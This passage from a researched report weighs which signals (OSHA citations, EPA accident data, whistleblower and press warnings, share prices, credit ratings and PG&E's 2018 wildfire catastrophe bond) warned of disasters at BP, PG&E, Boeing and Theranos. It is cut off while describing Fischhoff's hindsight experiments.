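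OSHA officials told the Center that BP had so many of these violations because it had not fixed the types of problem OSHA had already pointed out. This is good evidence about BP, but it makes it harder to compare BP with other refiners. A refinery with the same defects that had never had a thorough inspection could not have ignored the findings, and would probably have received ordinary "serious" citations. The data also left out 23 refineries in a voluntary programme that exempted them from these inspections, and 55 in states with their own safety agencies.

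The citation record was a poor predictor of the next disasters. The next refinery disaster was at a competitor's plant, Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where a fire killed seven workers on April 2, 2010. The state had cited that refinery in October 2008 for 17 serious process safety violations, then dropped 14 of them in negotiations and cut the penalty from $85,700 to $12,250. BP's next disaster came 18 days after Tesoro's, at a well rather than a refinery. The Toledo refinery did not have a fatal fire until 2022.

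### How a citation comes about

OSHA usually inspects a workplace because an employee has complained, another agency has referred a problem, someone has been killed or badly hurt, or the site is on a list for planned visits. The number of citations therefore depends on how often inspectors come and how thoroughly they look, as well as on how dangerous the site is.

Citation counts depend partly on how often inspectors visit. Suppose two refineries are equally dangerous, with 100 violations each, and an inspector finds ten new ones per visit. If complaints bring inspectors to the first refinery four times and to the second only once, the first will get 40 citations and the second ten. A refinery with fewer citations may even be more dangerous, if its workers are too frightened to complain.

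Planned inspections have a different bias. OSHA's main programme for them selects workplaces outside construction with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Refineries seldom qualify because their injury rates are low. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, argued that this method sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully, and misses firms that under-report injuries or have hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

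Inspections are also rare. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had about 35 qualified inspectors for more than 11,000 plants covered by its chemical accident rule, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a submission by former EPA staff. The agency aimed to inspect about 3% of the plants a year, or each plant about once every 33 years on average. AI companies have no comparable inspection record.

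Inspection dates can also mislead researchers. SafetyRecord's *Inspection #308314640*, an unofficial copy of OSHA's data, dates the inspection behind BP's $21 million fine to March 23, 2005, the day of the explosion. Someone who matched citations to accidents by year could easily mistake the inspection's 318 violations for a warning.

### Predicting ordinary injuries

Researchers can avoid the bias in how inspectors choose sites by studying inspections assigned at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that a Californian programme had picked at random and inspected with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study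 found no loss of jobs or sales.

Citations are hard to interpret because an inspection changes the workplace being inspected. A plant with several citations from last year may now be safer than it was, and safer than a similar plant that inspectors have never visited.

The same researchers then studied a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have prevented nearly as many.

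Ordinary injuries are predictable enough to decide where inspectors should go. They are common enough to study, since a drop of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, implies that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 in five years.

### Predicting accidents at chemical plants

The best data on larger accidents come from the EPA, which requires plants holding more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals to report their accidents from the previous five years. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) analysed the first two rounds of reports. In the first round, 1,173 of 15,145 plants (7.7%) reported at least one accident and 338 reported more than one. If the 1,896 accidents had fallen on plants at random, only about 109 plants would have had two or more.

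Some plants were evidently more accident-prone than others. Among the 10,446 that reported in both rounds, those with more accidents in the first period tended to have more in the second. An EPA document in the online archive ToxicDocs shows that 224 plants, 1.8% of the total, had 48% of the accidents between 2004 and 2013.

Much of the difference in accident risk between plants comes from their size and the chemicals they keep. Kleindorfer and colleagues scored each plant's hazard by dividing the largest amount of each chemical on site by its reporting threshold, taking the base-2 logarithm, and adding these up across chemicals. A plant with eight times the threshold of chlorine and four times the threshold of ammonia scores 3 + 2 = 5. Plants scoring below 5 had less than a 4% chance of an accident in five years, and those scoring between 50 and 150 had about a 40% chance. The chance also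 rose with the number of employees, from under 3% at plants with fewer than ten to nearly 30% at those with 1,000.

A large refinery would therefore rank near the top whether or not its managers were careless. Citations would help predict accidents only if they added information beyond a plant's size and chemicals. These studies did not test that, since they examined which rules covered a plant but not how often it had broken them. Plants under OSHA's process safety rule had a much higher accident risk, and size and chemicals explained only about half of the excess. Since only those plants can be cited under the rule, a simple count of citations would correlate with accidents even if the citations were unrelated to neglect.

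The researchers did test whether parent companies' finances were related to accidents, using data on 2,023 plants owned by 306 companies. Each doubling of a parent's debt relative to its equity went with a 12.2% higher risk of injury from a chemical accident at its plants, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's result for ordinary injuries. But each extra billion dollars of sales went with a 1.9% lower risk of an accident, so a company with sales as large as BP's would have looked low-risk in a model built on these results.

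Ordinary injury rates did not help predict these accidents. *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched 1,086 of the plants to their injury records for 1996 to 2000. Plants that had an accident causing a death, an evacuation, major property damage or environmental harm had injury rates 24% lower than the rest. This was because some kinds of plant, such as poultry processors, have many ordinary injuries but hold few dangerous chemicals. After adjusting for hazard, the study found no statistically significant link in either direction. Only 53 of the matched plants had such a serious accident, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

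Fatal accidents are rarer still. About one plant in 900 had one in the first reporting period, or roughly 17 plants nationwide. In the second round of reports, the Texas City refinery accounted for 15 of the 44 worker deaths and about one in eight of the injuries. A study of whether citations predict fatal explosions would have only a few dozen cases, and one refinery could change the result.

Regulators still have to decide how much weight to give a past accident. Under a 2024 EPA rule, one reportable accident triggers an independent safety audit. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would revise that rule. The Environmental Protection Network objects that the agency would either drop the audits or require them only after two accidents within five years. The EPA argues that many plants with one accident never have a second. The Network replies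 that 177 plants had more than one between 2014 and 2023, and that a single serious accident can expose faults that warrant an independent review.

Both points are consistent with the data. In the second round of reports, 774 plants had at least one accident and 196 had more than one, so auditing only after a second accident would cut the number of audits by roughly three-quarters. Texas City shows the risk of waiting. The furnace fire of March 2004 would probably have triggered an audit under the 2024 rule. The burns that September probably would not have counted as a second accident, because they came from hot water and steam, which are not on the EPA's list of chemicals.

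### The five cases compared

The table lists what regulators had formally found before each failure. The last column compares the fines with the refinery's profit for Texas City and with shareholder payouts for the other listed companies, as a rough guide to what each could afford.

| Failure | Citations beforehand | Did they concern the part that failed? | Fines compared with profit or payouts |
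|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Texas City (2005) | Three wilful and 82 serious in 20 years | One, from 1992, was about relief valves on another unit, but OSHA withdrew it | $77,860 collected in 20 years, about 40 minutes of the refinery's 2004 profit |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon (2010) | Five for the rig, all from 2002 and 2003; hundreds for BP's refineries | Two of the rig's were about the blowout preventer, but nearly eight years old | $87.4 million proposed for Texas City in 2009, about three days of that year's dividends |
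| PG&E wildfires (2017 and 2018) | Two over the Butte Fire; a large penalty and a criminal conviction over San Bruno | Yes for most of the 2017 fires, which began with trees hitting lines; no for the Camp Fire | $8.3 million for Butte, about four days of dividends; $1.6 billion for San Bruno, about two years of dividends |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) | A 2015 settlement of 13 FAA investigations | No, they were about factory work and records | $12 million paid at first, about 15 hours of 2015 share buybacks |
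| Theranos (2015) | Four deficiencies found by Arizona in April 2015 | Partly, since validation data were missing for three instruments | No profit to compare; it lost $149 million in 2012 and 2013 |

Only PG&E had recently been cited for the type of failure that came next, and even in its case the size of the fines was a poor guide to the danger. Its penalty for San Bruno was almost 200 times its fine for the Butte Fire, so anyone who ranked its problems by the size of the fines in the summer of 2017 would have worried about gas pipes rather than trees near power lines. Anyone who did the same for BP in April 2010 would have worried about the Texas City refinery rather than offshore drilling.

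## Which employee and press warnings arrive in time

Employees see much more of a workplace than inspectors, who visit for a few days every few years. At BP, Boeing and Theranos, employees or contractors described serious problems well before the worst harm. The table lists the main warnings from insiders and the dates when the public could read them.

| Who warned | Whom they told | When it became public | Before the worst harm? |
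|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City workers and contractors, in the Telos survey | The refinery's manager, January 2005 | After the explosion | No |
| Transocean staff, after gas entered a North Sea well | Some of its North Sea rigs, April 2010 | After the Deepwater Horizon blowout | No |
| PG&E employees, in interviews | NorthStar, the consultants in the state's inquiry, 2016 | May 2017 | Yes, but the main conclusions did not mention trees or wildfire |
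| A Boeing engineer who asked about MCAS and a single faulty vane | Colleagues at Boeing, 2015 | After both crashes | No |
| Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's Renton factory | The head of the 737 programme, June 2018 | December 2019 | No |
| Theranos laboratory staff | Holmes and New York officials, 2014; federal regulators and the Wall Street Journal, 2015 | October 2015 | Too late for patients tested since 2013, but in time for later ones |

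Several of these warnings reached someone who could act but had reasons not to. Pierson wrote to an executive who could have halted production but had aircraft to deliver. The manager at Texas City had asked for the survey himself and accepted its findings, but the refinery restarted the tower anyway.

Theranos is the only case in which insiders' warnings helped to end the harm. Cheung wrote to an agency that had no stake in the company's success and could demand the laboratory's records. She and her colleagues described problems an inspector could check, such as failed quality-control tests. That combination did not always work, because Theranos kept testing patients after Shultz complained to New York officials. The federal inspection was also partly a routine renewal, so it is unclear how much Cheung's complaint contributed.

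### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Five cases are too few to show how often employees or reporters are the first to expose wrongdoing. For fraud, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) provides a careful count. The researchers started with lawsuits that shareholders filed against large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They excluded suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, leaving 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it.

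In about a third of the cases the company itself revealed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. In the other 152, employees were the first to reveal it in 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) in 14.5%, the press in 13% and industry regulators in 13%. Auditors were first in about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, in 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the press's share rose to 24%.

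Reporters mostly pursue big stories at big companies. The Wall Street Journal or the New York Times was first to report 10 of the 11 frauds that daily news outlets exposed. The count may understate employees' role, since some could have secretly tipped off reporters.

These proportions show who spoke first, but not whether they spoke early enough to prevent much harm. On average, a company's share price fell by about 20% in the two days around the disclosure, so many investors had evidently not expected it.

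The same three economists later estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023). They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which led to much closer scrutiny of its former clients. As an invented example, suppose outsiders uncover fraud at 2% of ordinary companies but at 6% of Andersen's former clients. If both groups cheated equally often, about two-thirds of the fraud at ordinary companies went undetected.

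An estimated one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year (plausible range 7% to 14%). The estimated share of frauds that go undetected would be too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. It would be too low if some frauds went undetected even under the closer scrutiny, which is likely.

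Employees exposed 27 of the 216 frauds in the earlier study. If those 216 were only a third of all frauds, employees would expose about one in 25, although the two studies measured fraud slightly differently. Most employees who see fraud probably never expose it.

### Why warnings come out late

Fear of punishment is the most obvious reason employees wait to speak up. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of all employees who came forward hid their identity. Some were already in dispute with their employer. Of the cases with a named employee, 29% also involved a wrongful dismissal lawsuit, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the firing or the disclosure usually came first.

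Someone who expects retaliation has good reason to find another job before speaking out. Cheung wrote to the federal agency more than a year after she left Theranos. Such a delay also weakens the warning, because the company can say it has since fixed the problem.

A financial reward can make the risk of speaking up worth taking. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. A refinery worker who reports a dangerous vent stack usually hasn't uncovered a fraud on the government, so this law offers no reward.

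Non-disclosure agreements add the threat of a lawsuit if an employee reveals the company's information. A court might decide that the agreement did not cover evidence of danger to the public, but the employee would have to hire a lawyer to find out. Theranos's threats against Carreyrou's suspected sources were believable because it had already sued former employees.

Reporters usually need documents or a second witness, because one person's accusation is hard to defend against a company's denial. Iwasaki (2025) points out that collecting evidence takes time, and that employees need stronger proof to go to an outside agency than to report a problem inside the company. The records that would convince an editor or an agency are often ones the employee has promised not to share.

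Checking a story takes time even after a reporter has good sources. Carreyrou was working on Theranos by May 2015 and published in October. Gates had sent Boeing his questions about MCAS but had not yet published his article when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. Newspapers have good reason to ask a company to respond before they publish, because this protects it from false accusations. After a disaster, documents come out much faster because investigators can demand them and reporters know which records to request.

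### Why many complaints can be a good sign

Managers can act on much weaker evidence than a newspaper needs to publish, so an internal complaint should work faster. Listed companies in the United States have had to provide a channel for such complaints since 2002, and many use an anonymous hotline.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed companies. More than half concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Companies that received more reports had fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in them.

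The professors' 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives results from an earlier version of the study. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% lower settlements. Greater hotline use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

The number of complaints, like the number of reported incidents at Texas City, depends partly on how willing people are to report problems. Suppose two factories have 100 hazards each, and managers at both fix every hazard that is reported. At the first, employees trust their managers and report 40. At the second, employees are afraid and report five. The first factory has eight times as many complaints, but 60 hazards remain there, compared with 95 at the second.

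A high count can also mean that a factory has many hazards. A third factory with 400 hazards, where employees report one in ten, would also receive 40 complaints. To distinguish it from the first factory, an outsider would need to know how freely employees speak and what managers do with the reports.

These results do not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may have both more trusting employees and fewer legal problems. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines. The results are still a good reason not to aim for zero reports. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams had that goal, according to NAVEX Global (2018), but a company can easily reach it by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

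Vague reports can be useful too. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, found that second-hand reports and reports with few details did more, on average, to help companies avoid lawsuits and fines. They say this is because first-hand reports are more often about minor personal grievances, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand ones more often concern misconduct by a colleague. Some employees also withhold details until they meet someone they trust. A manager can follow up a vague report the same day, although a news editor would probably reject it.

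### What employees write in public

Outsiders rarely see hotline reports, but they can read Glassdoor, where employees review their employers anonymously. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke rules than in reviews of similar companies that did not. Examples include "favoritism", "harass", "hostile" and "bureaucracy", according to Good Jobs First, which collects data on corporate violations. Campbell and Shang combined the words into a risk score and tested whether it predicted violations in data they had not used to build it.

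The score improved predictions even after accounting for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. It rose before misconduct came to light and fell while regulators were acting on it. It also predicted later whistleblower complaints. It was most useful over longer periods and at companies with few past violations, where regulatory citations are least helpful because there are few of them.

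Such a score gives outsiders a reason to look more closely at a company but does not identify the hazard. "Hostile" could describe a bad supervisor or a manager who punishes people for reporting leaks. The score also covers a whole company, so BP's neighbours could not have used it to work out which refinery to worry about. Campbell and Shang name BP and Theranos among the firms where many employees probably saw the trouble early. But Glassdoor opened in 2008, three years after the Texas City explosion, so its reviews could not have warned anyone there.

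CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* describes similar research on employees' overall ratings of their companies. Ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way, mostly among older employees, people more likely to be managers, and people working in the same state as the headquarters. These employees were probably the ones who knew about the misconduct. Operators and maintenance crews are more likely to know about a physical hazard, so head-office ratings might reveal false accounts but miss a corroded pipe.

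### When a local newspaper closes

A newspaper can improve a company's behaviour even if it never publishes a major investigation, because managers know a reporter might find out what they do. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) noted in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* that the circulation of local newspapers in the United States had fallen by nearly half over two decades. They examined 26,450 violations at 10,647 factories, refineries, shops and other sites belonging to listed companies, and compared changes at sites where a local newspaper had closed with changes at sites where none had.

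In the three years after a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, so the typical violation probably became more serious or regulators punished it more heavily. The increases were concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and at sites of larger companies or those that had received more local coverage.

Because a declining local economy could both close newspapers and tempt companies to break rules, Heese and colleagues also looked at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers. Those closures also led to more violations. The figures cover only violations that regulators detected, so the true increase may be larger.

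Local newspapers have reasons to go easy on a big employer, which may buy advertising and employ many of their readers. The study suggests that newspapers still restrain companies, at least a little. It measures the effect on ordinary violations, so it cannot show that a reporter would have spotted the danger at a refinery. But an absence of bad news about the local plant is less reassuring in a county without a newspaper.

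### Early and late routes

In these cases internal reports gave the earliest warnings, but outsiders could not read them. Complaints to regulators also came before the newspaper investigation of Theranos, but patients could not read those either. Employee reviews are the best early sign open to everyone, although they are too vague to identify a particular danger. The press did best at Theranos, where Carreyrou published while the harm was still going on. The Seattle Times article on MCAS and FRONTLINE's investigation of PG&E came after people had died, and explained what had gone wrong.

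Publishing complaints as soon as regulators receive them would give the public earlier warning. Theranos's patients could have read Shultz's allegations in 2014. But companies would also face false accusations before anyone had checked them, and employees might complain less if they thought their employer could recognise them from the details. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by publishing only the number of complaints about each site and how long it took to investigate them.

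## Whether share prices, credit ratings and insurers saw the risk

Investors, lenders and insurers can lose a great deal of money when they overlook a dangerous firm, while reporters and regulators seldom do. They express their opinion of a firm as a price or a grade, and share prices and credit ratings are public. If they had noticed the danger at the five firms, those prices and grades should have moved before people were hurt, but mostly they moved afterwards. The best exception is the price investors charged PG&E for wildfire cover three months before the Camp Fire.

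### How a price registers danger

Share prices reflect expected future profits, so a possible disaster should lower a company's market value by the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and a disaster next year would cost it $30 billion. If investors put the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $300 million, or 0.15% of the company's value. If new evidence doubles the chance to 2%, the shares should fall by another 0.15%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

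A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, AAA is the highest grade, BBB- is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and D means default. A disaster affects the rating only if it might leave the firm unable to pay its lenders. BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon blowout without defaulting, so even an agency that had foreseen the accident could have kept rating BP as a fairly safe borrower.

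Insurers should give the most specific signal because a premium, unlike a share price, can apply to one kind of accident. Insurers set premiums to cover the claims they expect, plus costs and profit, and they can exclude a risk from a policy or refuse to cover it at all. But firms rarely publish the premiums they pay.

### Boeing's shares between the crashes

Boeing's shares reached a record $446.01 on March 1, 2019, four months after the Lion Air crash and nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Schaeffer's Investment Research, *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash*, 2019). The company's market value had tripled in just over three years (The East African, *Boeing shares down 10 percent after second 737 MAX crash*, 2019). KUOW, a Seattle radio station, attributed the record to worldwide demand for aircraft and to Boeing's buybacks.

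MCAS became public in November 2018, more than three months before the second 737 MAX crash. Boeing's shares closed lower on 11 trading days in a row that month. Some investors may have been worried about the MAX, but the shares had more than recovered by March 2019. They then fell about 5% in the week before the crash, an ordinary movement that is not evidence that anyone expected it.

After the second crash, Boeing's shares fell 11% in two days, their biggest two-day drop in almost a decade, as Katz, Jasper and Johnsson (2019) reported in *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*. The fall reduced the company's market value by $26 billion. According to Business Insider, 21 analysts still recommended buying the shares and two recommended selling.

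The size of the fall is weak evidence of whether investors had seen the danger. If investors give a disaster a probability *p* and it would cost the firm *L*, they have already taken *pL* off its market value. When the disaster happens, the value falls by the rest, (1 − *p*)*L*. Boeing's fall of $26 billion fits a probability of 0.1% and a loss of just over $26 billion, but it fits a probability of 10% and a loss of about $29 billion equally well. In the second case, investors would have marked Boeing down beforehand by about $3 billion, or little more than 1% of its value. Event studies, which compare a share's movement around a date with the market's, are therefore little use for measuring foresight when the date is that of the disaster itself.

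### PG&E's shares compared with other utilities'

A better test of foresight is whether a firm's shares lagged those of its peers before the failure. PG&E's *2017 Joint Annual Report to Shareholders* allows a rough version of this test. With dividends reinvested, $100 invested in PG&E at the end of 2012 grew to about $175 by the end of 2016, compared with about $169 for the Dow Jones Utilities Index. PG&E's shares did slightly better even though those four years included the penalty and conviction over San Bruno and Cal Fire's finding on the Butte Fire.

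A year later, after the October 2017 fires, the PG&E investment was worth about $132 and the index investment about $191. The comparison starts two years after the San Bruno explosion, which may have left PG&E's shares cheap in 2012, so some of the later gain may have been recovery. Even so, the comparison shows no sign that investors thought PG&E more likely than other utilities to start a catastrophic fire.

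Mirova, a fund manager with about $10.7 billion in assets, told Fortune (2019) that it had been avoiding PG&E partly because of San Bruno. It said this in January 2019, when PG&E was about to file for bankruptcy and Mirova could benefit from saying it had avoided the company.

After the Camp Fire, PG&E's shares fell by 64% before recovering by about a third, according to CFO (2019), a magazine for finance executives.

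### The $9 billion valuation of Theranos

Theranos had no publicly traded shares, so sceptics could not push its price down or profit by selling it short. Private investors valued it at $9 billion, according to Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018). Such valuations are usually the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. The buyers of those shares believe in the company, and the valuation does not reflect the views of investors who considered it and declined.

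A private company's valuation also stays the same until it next sells shares. On October 28, 2015, nearly two weeks after the Wall Street Journal's first article on Theranos, *Theranos may be seeking to raise $200 million in new funding* (Primack, 2015) reported that the company had recently decided to raise at least $200 million more. The article still used the $9 billion valuation.

According to the SEC, Theranos told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014 but took in little more than $100,000. Its $9 billion valuation was up to 90 times the promised revenue and nearly 90,000 times the actual revenue. Published accounts would probably have exposed the gap within months.

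### Credit ratings

Rating agencies did take PG&E's safety failures into account, but usually after the company had begun to bear the financial costs. In December 2011, 15 months after San Bruno, Standard & Poor's cut PG&E's rating by one grade (*PG&E Corp. And Utility Ratings Lowered To 'BBB'; Outlook Stable*, 2011). PG&E's *S&P Ratings Action* (2011), an internal email about the decision, explained that the agency expected PG&E to spend years rebuilding its gas operations, its reputation and its relations with regulators. Fitch Ratings (2011) cut its rating from A- to BBB+ the same month.

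S&P Global Ratings cut PG&E's credit rating three times in 2018, and the rating reached BBB- in November, according to the agency's *PG&E And The Year Of ESG And Sustainable Finance* (2019). PG&E must therefore have started the year at A- or higher.

| Date | S&P's grade for PG&E | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | BBB, down from BBB+ | The San Bruno explosion, 15 months earlier |
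| Start of 2018 | A- or higher | The October 2017 fires, whose causes officials had not yet published |
| November 15, 2018 | BBB- | The Camp Fire, one week earlier |
| January 7, 2019 | B | Growing public anger and reports of a possible bankruptcy |
| January 14, 2019 | CC | PG&E's announcement that it would file for bankruptcy |
| By early February 2019 | D | The bankruptcy filing |

S&P had raised PG&E's credit rating by at least two grades since 2011, a period that included the Butte Fire and the company's criminal conviction. The upgrades were defensible as a judgement about debt, because PG&E had paid for San Bruno and remained profitable, but they did not show whether its power lines were safe.

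All three major credit rating agencies had downgraded PG&E by the middle of 2018, the company told investors on an earnings call transcribed by Statementdog, a site for stock investors. The downgrades came before the Camp Fire, but the agencies were reacting to what PG&E might owe for the 2017 fires and did not claim that another fire was likely.

Even after the Camp Fire, S&P expected lawmakers and regulators to keep supporting PG&E, because California needed financially healthy utilities to meet its renewable energy targets. It changed its mind in January, as public anger grew and the state accused PG&E of falsifying gas safety records. S&P cut PG&E's rating five grades at once, from BBB- to B, and Moody's also cut the parent company's rating by five that week, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E Gets Second Junk Grade After Moody's Credit Downgrade*. Fitch still rated PG&E BBB- when the company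 announced that it would file for bankruptcy, then cut it straight to C, The Bond Buyer reported.

### BP without an insurer

Insurers could give little warning about BP because the company had stopped insuring most of its large losses long before its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005. Most large companies bought insurance against large losses and paid for small ones themselves. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 1993) explained why BP had abandoned this practice for property damage, accidents and lawsuits. After the explosion, most of the liability stayed with BP, according to Insurance Insider's *BP's strategy will limit industry bill*.

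Self-insurance made financial sense for BP, which could absorb a loss of billions. But it also meant that no outside underwriter had to price the risk of an explosion at a BP refinery. An underwriter with its own money at stake could have asked for inspection reports and maintenance records that the neighbours never saw, and might have charged more to insure Texas City than other refineries.

### The wildfire bond of August 2018

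PG&E had $842 million of liability insurance covering wildfires for the year from August 2017 and arranged about $1.4 billion for the following year, according to *Wildfire-Related Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts. About $200 million of the new cover came from a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond put their money into an account that holds safe assets, and earn the return on those assets plus a coupon, a yearly payment for taking the risk. If losses pass an agreed threshold, some or all of the money goes to the insured company instead of back to the investors.

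*Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)*, an entry in Artemis' directory of catastrophe bonds, describes a bond that would begin to pay out once claims against PG&E for wildfire damage passed $1.25 billion in a year. The firm that modelled the risk put the chance of this at 1.35% a year, or about once in 74 years, and the expected loss at 1.01% of the money invested. PG&E first offered a coupon of 6% to 6.5%, but investors wanted more and got 7.5%, an increase that Artemis called rare.

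The bond's 7.5% coupon sets a rough upper limit on how dangerous investors thought PG&E was. It would just cover their losses if they expected to lose everything about once in 13 years. They also wanted a profit and an extra return for buying the first bond of its kind, so they probably put the chance of losing everything at between 1% and 7.5% a year, or between 3% and 21% over the bond's three years.

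With fees, the wildfire catastrophe bond cost PG&E about $26.8 million a year, according to Artemis' *PG&E's wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium*. The modelled loss was about $2 million a year. PG&E also paid $136.5 million a year for the part of its liability cover that came from a Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary.

The modelled risk of losses reaching the bond's threshold looks low beside PG&E's own accounts. The company had recorded $1.1 billion of claims from the Butte Fire over 2016 and 2017. In the second quarter of 2018, just before the sale, it recorded another $2.5 billion for the October 2017 fires. One recent fire season had cost about twice the threshold and another had come close to it, although the modelled chance of such a year was 1 in 74. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the bond covered only property damage and PG&E's totals included other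 claims. Two bad seasons are also a small sample. But investors who asked for a higher coupon had good reason to, even without inside knowledge.

The Camp Fire began in November 2018, about three months after the bond was sold. Brokers marked the bond down that month, and in May 2019, when Cal Fire blamed PG&E's transmission lines for the fire, Artemis expected investors to lose all their money.

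This was the best financial warning before any of the five failures, because it was public, came in time and concerned the kind of accident that followed. It was weaker evidence that PG&E was unusually careless. Under a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility can owe for property damage from its equipment even if it was not negligent, so part of the price reflected the state's law and dry weather, which Edison would also have faced.

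### Sustainability indexes and ratings

Some investors rely on indexes and ratings meant to identify responsible companies, and these did worse than the bond. The Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes removed BP on May 31, 2010, almost six weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, as Tickle (2010) reported in *BP Removed from Dow Jones Sustainability Indexes*. The managers used emergency rules to remove it before their annual review, according to 3BL Media's *BP's chickens are finally coming home to roost*. BP had therefore stayed in the indexes through the Alaskan spill, a criminal conviction and OSHA's record fine.

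FTSE4Good, a rival index, dropped BP later that year, partly because of the company's "history of similar incidents", according to domain-b's *BP excluded from FTSE4Good ethical index*. That history had been public for years while BP was a member.

PG&E was added to the Dow Jones index in 2017, the year of the fires. The research firm MSCI, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance matters, had better information and still made little use of it. MSCI's *Wildfire Engulf PG&E Corporation* describes how its analysts cited the NorthStar report's criticism of PG&E's safety progress in September 2017, a month before the fires. MSCI had also scored PG&E between 0 and 1.1 out of 10 for managing its effects on land and wildlife for five years. But that score made up only 11% of the overall rating, which stayed at BBB until September 2018. MSCI then lowered it to BB and raised the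 weight to 21%. (These letters are MSCI's own and say nothing about debt.)

The low score mostly reflected old groundwater pollution and the San Bruno explosion, so it was not a forecast of fires. Still, it shows a problem with any single grade, because good marks for clean energy can hide a very bad one for safety.

### Why investors miss such risks

The most alarming facts were internal, so they could not have affected prices unless someone leaked them. These included the FAA's estimate of 15 more MAX crashes and the wear on a hook on PG&E's tower. The law generally forbids insiders from trading on such knowledge, so it is also unlikely to reach prices through their trades.

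Shareholders also cannot lose more than they have invested, and any further losses fall on lenders, customers and victims. PG&E estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. Insurers expected to pay about $2.2 billion, or 7% of that. When a firm can do more damage than it is worth, a careful investor has no reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one five times as bad.

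Investors take a death into account only to the extent that it costs the company money. OSHA's fine for the Texas City explosion was about 2% of the refinery's profit the year before. An investor who knew in advance that the refinery would explode would have had some reason to sell BP's shares, but the workers would have had a much stronger reason to stay away.

A change in who pays for accidents can change a company's credit rating even if the danger stays the same. California has since created a $21 billion wildfire fund and limited what shareholders must pay. Utility Dive reported that Moody's later raised PG&E's rating, partly because the company had become better at preventing fires and partly because of these protections. The protections help PG&E's investors and lenders but do not make people who live near the lines safer, and readers cannot tell from the rating how much of the upgrade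 came from better fire prevention.

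## Hindsight and false alarms

Investors and rating agencies mostly failed to foresee these disasters, yet the warnings look obvious to anyone who reads the investigations today, partly because the reader knows how each case ended. To judge what a sign was worth at the time, an observer has to ignore the outcome, which people do badly, and find out how often the same sign appears at firms where nothing went wrong.

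### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

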